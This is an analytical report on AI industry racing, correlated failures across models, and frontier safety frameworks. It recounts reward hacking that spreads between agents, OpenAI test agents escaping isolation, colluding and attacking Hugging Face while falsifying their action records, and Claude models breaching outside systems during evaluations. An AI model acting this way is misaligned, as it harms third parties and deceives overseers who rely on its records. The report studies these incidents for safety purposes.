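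OpenAI went further in late September, when it scrapped the release of a model over concerns about whether it stayed within what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-6.1 Astra. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said outsiders needed a way to find out how companies make such choices. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so withdrawing its successor probably did the company less harm than withdrawing its only competitive model would have.

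These cases only partly fit the idea that companies take more risk when they are behind. Anthropic waited when it had a lead, and Google in 2022 and OpenAI in December 2025 reacted strongly to a rival's success. But OpenAI slowed Astra while trying to catch up. A company's written policy, a recent accident and the kind of danger a model poses may matter as much as whether the company is ahead or behind.

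### Why cause is hard to prove

To show that a rival caused a company to hurry a launch, an investigator has to know when the company would have launched otherwise. Companies rarely publish their planned dates, and those dates can change several times for ordinary reasons. The release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December would have looked much the same to outsiders whether OpenAI had always planned that date or had brought the launch forward by two weeks.

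Companies also face other pressures to move quickly. Mills reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic needed to offer steadily better models to justify the multitrillion-dollar stock market valuations they hoped for. A company in this position might hurry even if no rival had released anything. If two companies are preparing at the same time to list their shares, both may speed up, and each will seem to be responding to the other.

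Governments can change launch dates too. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to have access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* (Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati) describes growing confusion in the industry about which models the government wanted to review. Someone who compared only launch dates could mistake this delay for caution by OpenAI or indifference to its rivals.

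A rival can also affect a company's launch before releasing anything itself. If a company expects a competitor's model in March, it may cut its testing short in February and launch first. The release dates will then make it look as if that company started the race.

Counting publicly reported cases is also a poor way to estimate how often companies hurry or wait. Companies announce their own delays, which make them look responsible, but they have less reason to admit that they hurried. Worried employees tell reporters about shortened tests, but have less reason to leak that a test went as planned.

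### What data would show it

Launch dates alone are not enough. An investigator would also need several internal records for each release.

| Record | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| When the final version was ready for testing, and when the company released it | How much time testers had |
| Which tests the company planned, and which it completed | Whether testers did less or only worked faster |
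| Every planned launch date, and when each one changed | Whether the company brought the launch forward |
| When the company learned of a rival's launch | Whether the news came before the change of plan |
| When staff began to use the model for their own work | Whether deployment began before testing ended |

The most useful comparison would be between releases where a rival launched unexpectedly during testing and similar releases where none did. The launch has to be a surprise, because a company will have already planned around one it expected. The models also have to be similar, since a minor update needs less testing than a new system. If companies shortened testing only after surprise launches, and dropped tests they had planned, competition would be the likely cause.

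It could take years to collect enough cases. Suppose that testing time typically varies by about 15 days from one release to the next, and that a rival's surprise launch shortens it by 10 days on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an investigator would need about 35 releases that coincided with a surprise launch and 35 that did not. If three companies each made six major releases a year, and half of these coincided with a surprise launch, this would take about four years. By then, the companies might have changed how they test their models.

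Internal messages could settle individual cases much sooner. A written order to drop a planned test because a rival had just launched would be stronger evidence than any pattern of dates. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies might see such messages, and lawsuits like California's could force companies to hand them over.

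## Can AI systems from different companies fail at the same time?

AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, even though the companies build them separately. Researchers have measured this in quizzes, forecasting, programming and simulated trading. These tests do not show that dangerous failures would happen at the same time, and the most serious known incidents of 2026 each began inside one company. But those incidents point to weaknesses that several companies share.

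AI systems can fail together in four ways. Many users may rely on one model, so a single fault reaches all of them. Separate models may share a weakness because their developers used similar data and training methods. A failure may spread from one AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) to others that work with it. Rival companies may also all skip the same test because they are in a hurry.

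### Five systems and one shared flaw

Suppose five companies each sell a system that detects cyberattacks, and each system misses 10% of new attacks. If the systems fail independently, an attack has a 0.001% chance (0.1⁵) of getting past all five. But if half of each system's misses come from one flaw that all five share, that flaw alone lets 5% of attacks past every system.

| Outcome for a new attack | Systems fail independently | Half of the failures come from a shared flaw |
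|---|---|---|
| It gets past a given system | 10% | 10% |
| It gets past at least one system | 41% | 28% |
| It gets past at least three | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| It gets past all five | 0.001% | 5% |

The shared flaw makes all the systems 5,000 times as likely to fail at once, but a company that tests only its own system measures a 10% failure rate with or without it. Attacks that get past at least one system also become less common, so the industry may look safer until every system fails. The same thing happened to the two banks that lent to the same industry.

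Even if only a tenth of each system's misses came from the shared flaw, 1% of attacks would get past all five systems, which is 1,000 times the rate for independent systems.

### When everyone relies on one model

Farmers who all plant the same crop can lose everything to one disease. Computer scientists call the similar danger from shared software "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes the best-known theoretical result on it, published by Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2021. When competing firms all use the same algorithm to judge people, they make the same mistakes, and society can end up worse off than if the firms had relied on separate, less consistent judgements. This can happen even if the algorithm is more accurate than each judgement it replaces.

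Suppose the staff at two banks each wrongly refuse 12% of good loan applicants, and their mistakes are independent. A good applicant who applies to both has a 1.4% chance of being refused twice. Now suppose both banks switch to the same algorithm, which wrongly refuses only 10%. It refuses the same people at both banks, so 10% of good applicants cannot get a loan from either. That is about seven times as many as before, even though each bank has become more accurate.

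The banks can end up worse off too. Suppose that applicants with two offers choose between them at random. Each bank then gets about 49.3 of every 100 good applicants if both rely on staff and 45 if both use the algorithm. Suppose also that the algorithm saves each bank as much as it would earn from four customers. Each bank then gains by adopting the algorithm whatever its rival does, but if both adopt it, each ends up with the equivalent of 49 customers, slightly fewer than when both relied on staff. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with a shared algorithm in place of an early release.

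Kleinberg and Raghavan's result shows that monoculture can do harm, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Real customers can also choose among several AI models, so the result matters more if those models share blind spots.

AI systems from different companies could fail at the same time if they share training data with gaps in it. Cohen and colleagues consider a rare group of people whom a lender should approve. If the group makes up one in 1,000 applicants, a sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group, however many models there are. With a sample of 5,000, the chance of missing the group falls below 1%.

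### Different models, the same mistakes

When two models both answer a question wrongly, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this happened 42% of the time on one set of questions, compared with the roughly 13% expected if the models had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, it happened 60% of the time. Some of the models were closely related, such as two of Meta's Llama models that gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. But agreement was also strong between models with no obvious connection.

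AI systems from different companies can also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means that the errors move exactly in step. For human forecasters, the figures typically range from 0.1 to 0.3. Even unrelated models would show some correlation, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The lower human figures suggest that surprises don't explain all of the correlation, though those figures come from earlier research.

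In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models from several companies write programs for 224 problems and compared which tests the programs failed. If two programs each fail three out of ten tests, they would share 0.9 failed tests on average by chance. At the study's average level of overlap, they would share about 2.3. About two thirds of pairs of programs overlapped significantly more than chance would predict, and this rose to 72% on tests of unusual inputs, such as the largest number a program had to handle.

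Nogueira and colleagues then took a majority vote among five programs, which should correct a mistake that only one or two of them make. The vote achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. When all five came from the same model, it achieved only 24%. Using several companies' models therefore helps, but much less than a buyer who assumed independence would expect.

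In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 people independently wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

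Most of the failures came from one mistake. The programs had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in different programming languages. Among pairs of faulty programs by different agents, 87 out of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

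A majority vote still helped. On average, single programs failed on 387 inputs and groups of three failed on 131. But the worst groups failed on 419, because two programs that make the same mistake outvote a third that is right.

These studies of code cannot fully establish whether models fail together because of how their developers trained them or because some problems are hard for anyone. The second explanation could account for the shared failures among Knight and Leveson's programmers, who had no training data in common beyond their education. A hospital that depends on the software is affected the same way in either case, but the remedy differs. Training models on different data would not help with a problem that confuses everyone, but a clearer specification might.

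Shared mistakes matter even more when one AI system checks another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) points out that two companies can be legally and financially independent and still use models with the same blind spots. Suppose one AI system writes faulty code in 10% of cases and another misses 10% of faults. If the failures are independent, a fault goes undetected in 1% of cases. But if each system fails on a random half of the hardest fifth of cases and never on the rest, a fault goes undetected in 5% of cases, although each system's overall failure rate is still 10%.

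AI systems that write, defend and test software may fail together. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured all three at once. Different methods of checking, such as mathematical proof, can catch many faults that a second language model would miss.

### Are better models more alike?

Models could become more alike as they improve, because they all give more right answers. That would be harmless if they agreed only when they were right. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for similarities in the models' behaviour beyond their agreement on right answers.

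Researchers gave seven models 64 situations in a simulated financial market, with information about an asset's true value, its price, recent trends and analysts' opinions. A sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value, so the researchers removed the part of each model's trades that this gap explained and compared the rest. The unexplained parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

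The correlation limits how much a mixture of models can help. If N models have an average correlation of ρ, and each one's leftover trades have a variance of σ², the variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

In the study, each model had a variance (σ²) of 0.021, and the correlation between models (ρ) was about 0.48. Averaging five models would reduce the variance to about 0.012, compared with 0.004 if they were independent. No number of models could reduce it below 0.010.

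This is weaker evidence about different companies than it looks. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs, and very few pairs come from the same company. With so few same-company pairs, even a large effect of sharing a company might not have been statistically significant. The leftover trades may also include reasonable responses to news, not just mistakes.

The researchers also ran markets in which copies of a single model traded alongside random traders. With accurate information, the AI traders' agreement kept the price closer to the true value. But it also meant that false information could mislead them all at once. When every trader saw commentary that falsely claimed the value they had been shown was 25% to 30% too high and advised them to trade on a lower one, prices in markets made up entirely of AI traders strayed five to seven times as far from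 the true value as in markets with only random traders.

Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models had more distinctive patterns of failure, while weaker ones tended to fail on the same tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* supports the opposite finding, by Ross and colleagues, that more accurate models are more alike. The studies measure different things, since two programs can fail the same test in different ways, and most of the models they tested are well behind the best of late 2026. It is therefore unsettled whether models' failures become more alike as the models improve.

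Joint failures can become rarer even as the models' failures become more correlated. If two models each fail 10% of the time and 40% of one's failures coincide with the other's, they fail together 4% of the time. If improved versions each fail only 2% of the time but 80% of their failures coincide, they fail together 1.6% of the time. The danger is that people will rely on the better models for more important work and stop keeping an alternative.

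### How cheating spreads between agents

Companies increasingly have AI agents work in teams, where a failure can spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that would pass several tests, one of which was faulty. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test. This is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

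When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In other experiments, agents could see their teammates' earlier work and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In those experiments, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both gives other agents permission and shows them a method that works. The second effect would explain why agents copied rejected cheats. It also limits how far the result applies, because no honest program could pass the experiment's faulty test, while most real tasks have an honest solution.

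To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and nobody labelled its work as accepted. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12% instead of 30%. None of the agents in these networks cheated on the next problem, although cheating did carry over to new problems in one of the smaller experiments.

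Every agent in the networks used the same OpenAI model, so the results show how a failure can spread between copies of one model, not between models from different companies. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat. Adding such a model to a network might slow the spread, but Vaid did not try this. Not every Anthropic model resisted cheating. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

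### The attack on Hugging Face

A failure spread between real agents in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed outside account. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a set of practice tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

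METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they got them. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions, and METR found small false entries in about 7% of the records it assessed.

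Together, the agents achieved things that none could have managed alone. Some ran experiments that could have ruined their own scores but would give the others useful information. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided up further. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from that agent, directly or through others. Testing each agent separately would have missed much of what made the group dangerous.

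METR's account has limits. Two of its staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long records to examine, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

### One company's fault or the industry's?

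OpenAI was responsible for the test, its impossible tasks and the failure to keep the agents apart. Fortune (2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. If rivals had no similar problems, the incident would be evidence about OpenAI alone.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) stresses the differences from OpenAI's case. Claude had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left a connection open, so Claude did not have to break out. It treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic initially considered this closer to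 an operational failure than to a fault in its models.

Within five weeks, Anthropic had changed its assessment. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the models' behaviour: they explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The British government test that led Anthropic to pause some training is especially hard to blame on a false description, because the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

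Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, according to SecurityWeek. The company's first search had missed it. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

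The two companies' agents therefore had a similar tendency to keep looking for a way to complete a task when they should have stopped. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks contribute to this. If a task is easy to cheat on, or impossible without cheating, training rewards the model for cheating. In one check, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its training environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks.

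The company then tested its suspicion by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Several of Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused it at OpenAI. Anthropic does not believe they were the only cause of its own incidents. But other developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, so the same fault could easily arise in several companies' models without any contact between the companies.

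The companies also missed similar safety checks. OpenAI took a week to notice its agents' attack, and Anthropic didn't find its April incident until July. Anthropic admits that real-time monitoring of its test records could have revealed the problem sooner. It also says it was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them by spring 2026.

That suggests Anthropic was in a hurry, but it does not show that rivals were the reason. Anthropic does not say that it delayed better monitoring to keep up with rivals. It also stopped changing its training environments for about a month in April to repair them, which a company that cared only about speed would not have done.

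AI systems from different companies could also fail at the same time because of a shared supplier. All four of Anthropic's incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A supplier that built tests for several developers could repeat an error at each of them, even if their models had nothing in common.

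The attack on Hugging Face was OpenAI's failure, but the weaknesses behind it probably extend across the industry. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, but these did not all happen at once. Anthropic's began in January, and the public heard about so many that summer partly because one company's disclosure prompted another to look for its own. Similar failures at different times are evidence of a shared weakness, but they do much less damage than a simultaneous failure would.

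### Failures that stayed local

A shared weakness causes a joint failure only if something triggers it in many systems at about the same time. The trigger could be false information that reaches every trading model, as in the simulated market. It could also be a new kind of attack that works on every company's models, or an update to software they all use. Without such a trigger, systems with the same flaw may fail months apart, and the companies can learn from the first failure.

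In 2026, OpenAI's agents recruited one another, but the attack did not spread to other companies' agents. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. Fifteen systems ran it before the library's security tools removed it after about an hour. Another Claude model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic also widened its search to 481 million records and found no further cases of this kind.

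Differences between models and safeguards probably prevented some shared failures. Of the 48 programs in the missile experiment, 27 never failed, including every program by OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the initial tests. Almost every instance of some OpenAI models copied cheats that Claude Opus 5.5 did not copy. The Claude models in the 2026 incidents were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, and the company says those safeguards would have blocked their actions. A customer who kept a second company's model in reserve would therefore have some protection, though less than if the models were fully independent.

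None of these incidents became an industry-wide disaster, which suggests that local failures don't often spread, but it is weak evidence about rare events. If the chance of a joint disaster were 5% a year, the industry would still have a 77% chance of getting through five years without one. Past incidents also happened when people could still do most important work without AI. The same fault would do more damage once hospitals, banks and government offices could not operate without it.

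## Did the companies' risk plans allow for careless rivals and shared failures?

Since 2023, frontier developers have planned in writing for careless rivals, mostly by reserving the right to relax their own rules. They have planned much less for failures that affect several companies at once. Any such plans are in the companies' frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies in which a developer explains how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them.

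In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say that Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since followed. They add that the frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Their commentary appeared on the website of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, but the views are their own.

### How a framework works

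A company first names a threat, such as cyberattacks. It then sets a capability threshold, which describes what a model would need to be able to do to make that threat much worse. The company tests its new models against the threshold, and if a model crosses it, the company adds safeguards before it goes further.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet this definition and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Less than a year and a half earlier, OpenAI had said in *Preparedness Framework v2* that it was confident its best models could not yet cause severe harm in areas such as biology and cybersecurity,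 even without safeguards.

Frameworks usually deal with one company's models. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the case that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe rests on claims about Anthropic's own models, including its experience with earlier ones. It makes sense for each company to assess its own models, because it can test, repair and withdraw them but knows little about how its rivals' models behave. However, these separate assessments can't reveal a flaw that matters mainly because everyone shares it. In the earlier example of five systems that detect cyberattacks, each company measured the same 10% failure rate whether or not all five systems were likely to fail together.

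### Anthropic's promise to pause, and its exceptions

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the protections each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready, the company would pause development and deployment.

According to Williams and Freund, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened this exception so that it could lower its protections if any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It promised that if it did this, it would also press the US government to regulate the danger.

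The promise to pause was therefore always conditional, although many people did not read it that way. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in which it attributes the change to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the total risk from AI depends on all developers, so one company cannot keep it low alone. If a careful company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world could end up less safe than if the company had never paused.

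Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the promise because of what its rivals might do in future.

Companies have good reasons to change a policy before a crisis. A company that rewrote its rules in the same week that they required it to stop would be hard to trust afterwards. Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger expensive protections or even a pause.

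The collective action problem alone did not make the change to Anthropic's policy necessary, since the old policy already allowed the company to lower its protections if a rival was careless. The most important change was to the starting point. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high level of future protections and lower it if rivals did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and raises it if rivals are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

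This could matter a great deal in an assurance game, where each company prefers to wait if the other waits. If both follow the old rule, they begin by waiting, and neither has a reason to stop waiting. If both follow the new rule, each carries on until it has strong evidence that the other is being careful. Neither provides that evidence while it carries on, so both may continue even though both would rather wait.

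### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic did not lower any protections already in place. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. These protections include automated filters, security controls and limits on access.

It also promises that once its AI begins to speed up AI research dramatically, it will keep central records of all critical development work. It will use AI to search these records for signs of trouble, including suspicious behaviour by its own models and staff. It will also carry out ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. But security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

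The new policy also requires two kinds of document. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals and grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished building an automated way to find weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that covers its public models and its riskier internal ones. Including internal models partly addresses the danger that a company delays a public release while it uses the same model internally.

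An appendix sets out two situations in which Anthropic must delay its most capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good.

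Neither rule applies to a close race with one careless company. Anthropic has no clear lead in such a race, so the first rule does not bind it, and a single careless rival releases it from the second. Yet the race models treat this situation as especially dangerous, and it may also be common. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

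Anthropic could still choose to pause in a close race. In April, after readers asked for clarification, it added that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks pausing is appropriate. In the current text, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing even when the appendix does not require it.

### What GovAI's researchers and critics thought

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later approved of it, with reservations. In their view, Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the third because it was honest about what the company would do. If Anthropic had relied on the exception, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

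They also thought that Anthropic probably would not have paused under the old policy. If so, the public lost less protection than the change in wording suggests. But the old promise made it embarrassing to deploy a model without adequate protections, and they worried that admitting to unacceptable danger in a Risk Report would attract much less attention than a pause.

They also worry that some of the many companies that based their frameworks on Anthropic's might use its decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like a Risk Report. They add that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

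The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, arguing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. This is a serious objection even if the new policy is better. Some people who judged Anthropic by its old policy may have known about the exception, but a promise that many people misunderstand can still mislead them. A company that benefits from the misunderstanding has a duty to correct it.

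The lack of a threshold for cyberattacks in Anthropic's new policy looks worse now than it did in February. The old policy never listed cyberattacks as a formal category but did mention them, and Anthropic removed those references. Williams and Freund guessed that the company thought such attacks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the summer's most serious incidents were break-ins by AI agents, and Anthropic itself had restricted its Mythos models for months because it feared cyberattacks, although no threshold required it to.

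### Later versions and a threshold met

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. One revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Another redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to disclose when it removes material from a public Risk Report. It also lets Anthropic show the complete report to as few as 200 employees. Under earlier versions, all staff with regular clearance received it. None of the revisions restored the promise to pause. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

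The threshold for automated research has caused the most trouble. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of progress. If a year's progress would normally be equivalent to using 9 times as much computing power, doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, which is equivalent to using 81 times as much. The company has to estimate what progress would have been without AI's help, because nobody can observe it.

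Anthropic estimated in August that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

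Zinner also reports that on 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, though it had not designated its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as having crossed it. The rules about competitors apply to models beyond this threshold that Anthropic has built or is about to build. The company may soon have to decide, largely from the outside, whether it has a clear lead and whether its rivals are careful enough.

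Later that month, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He presented the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. The company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). So a company can slow down without having promised to, and investors will not necessarily punish it. But a rival deciding last spring whether to be careful could not have counted on a delay that Anthropic had not promised. Anthropic plans to produce a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, which may make such decisions easier to predict (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

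### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI added a clause about rivals in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company may adjust its requirements, subject to four conditions, if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

| What OpenAI must do | What this prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed | A response to rumours | OpenAI judges the evidence itself |
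| Publicly acknowledge the adjustment | A secret change | Publicity does not stop the change |
| Assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm | A large increase in danger | How large an increase is "meaningful" |
| Keep its safeguards more protective | Sinking to the careless rival's level | The rival's safeguards may be very weak |

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception in one useful way, because OpenAI has to wait until a rival releases a dangerous system, while Anthropic could have acted when a rival was about to reach a threshold. A company that acts on a forecast may lower its protections in response to a danger that never appears. It could also start the race it feared, if the rival notices and lowers its own protections.

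Outside critics found the framework too loose in other ways. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it is too vague about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The post also points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities, which it had to do the following year because of Astra.

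OpenAI responded to Astra by strengthening its safeguards. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes tighter security for research, more monitoring of models' written reasoning and further alignment research. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required. That is a substantial increase for a company that was trying to catch up. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework that August, but two weeks later it still judged Astra by the existing thresholds.

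### How small additions become a large risk

Anthropic and OpenAI both take into account marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to what already exists. The idea makes most sense for deliberate misuse. If a careless company already offers a model that helps people make weapons, a similar model from a second company gives them little extra help, so withholding the second model would prevent almost no harm.

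But small additions can accumulate. Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2%, and that a company may release a model if it adds no more than a tenth to the existing risk. The first release raises the chance to 2.2%. The next company starts from 2.2% and may raise it to 2.42%. After five releases, the chance is

2% × 1.1⁵ = 3.2%,

which is 61% higher than at the start. Each company can truthfully report that it added only a tenth. If three companies each made six such releases in a year, the 18 releases would raise the chance to about 11%.

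The companies could prevent this by measuring every increase from the same starting point and sharing one allowance for the total. If five releases together could add no more than 10%, each could add only about 1.9%. But the companies would have to agree on the starting point and how to divide the allowance, which is another collective action problem.

OpenAI's conditions would not reliably prevent the 61% increase. The company has to reject an adjustment that meaningfully increases the overall risk, but it may consider a 10% increase too small to matter, and the conditions do not require it to add up earlier increases. They also apply only when OpenAI relaxes its safeguards, so a series of models released under the normal rules could raise the total risk without triggering them.

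The requirement to stay more protective does not solve the problem either. Suppose a careless company blocks half of all dangerous requests, and four others each block 95%. Each of the four could drop to 60% and still be more protective than the careless one, but it would let through 40% of dangerous requests instead of 5%, or eight times as many. This might do little further harm if criminals could already get the same help from the careless company. Otherwise, OpenAI's condition on overall risk should stop it from making the change, provided it judges the risk correctly.

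Anthropic relies more on disclosure. If it finds that the industry's total risk is high and partly justifies going ahead by its own small contribution to that risk, it must publish how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and how this affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must approve the decision if this argument plays a major part in it. The company also promises to disclose when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total.

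Under these rules, a reader who compared several Risk Reports might notice that the total risk had risen from 2% to 3.2%. But the policy sets no maximum above which Anthropic must stop, so its leaders could report the increase accurately and still approve the next model.

Marginal risk is a much weaker excuse when the danger comes from an accident. Anthropic's or OpenAI's model is no less likely to escape human control because a rival's model has escaped. In the earlier game between two companies, the first deployment created a 5% chance of disaster and the second raised it to 9.75%. The second company therefore increased the existing risk by 95%, far more than any reasonable allowance. A company that reasoned about accidents as if they were misuse would badly underestimate how much risk it adds.

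### Four frameworks compared

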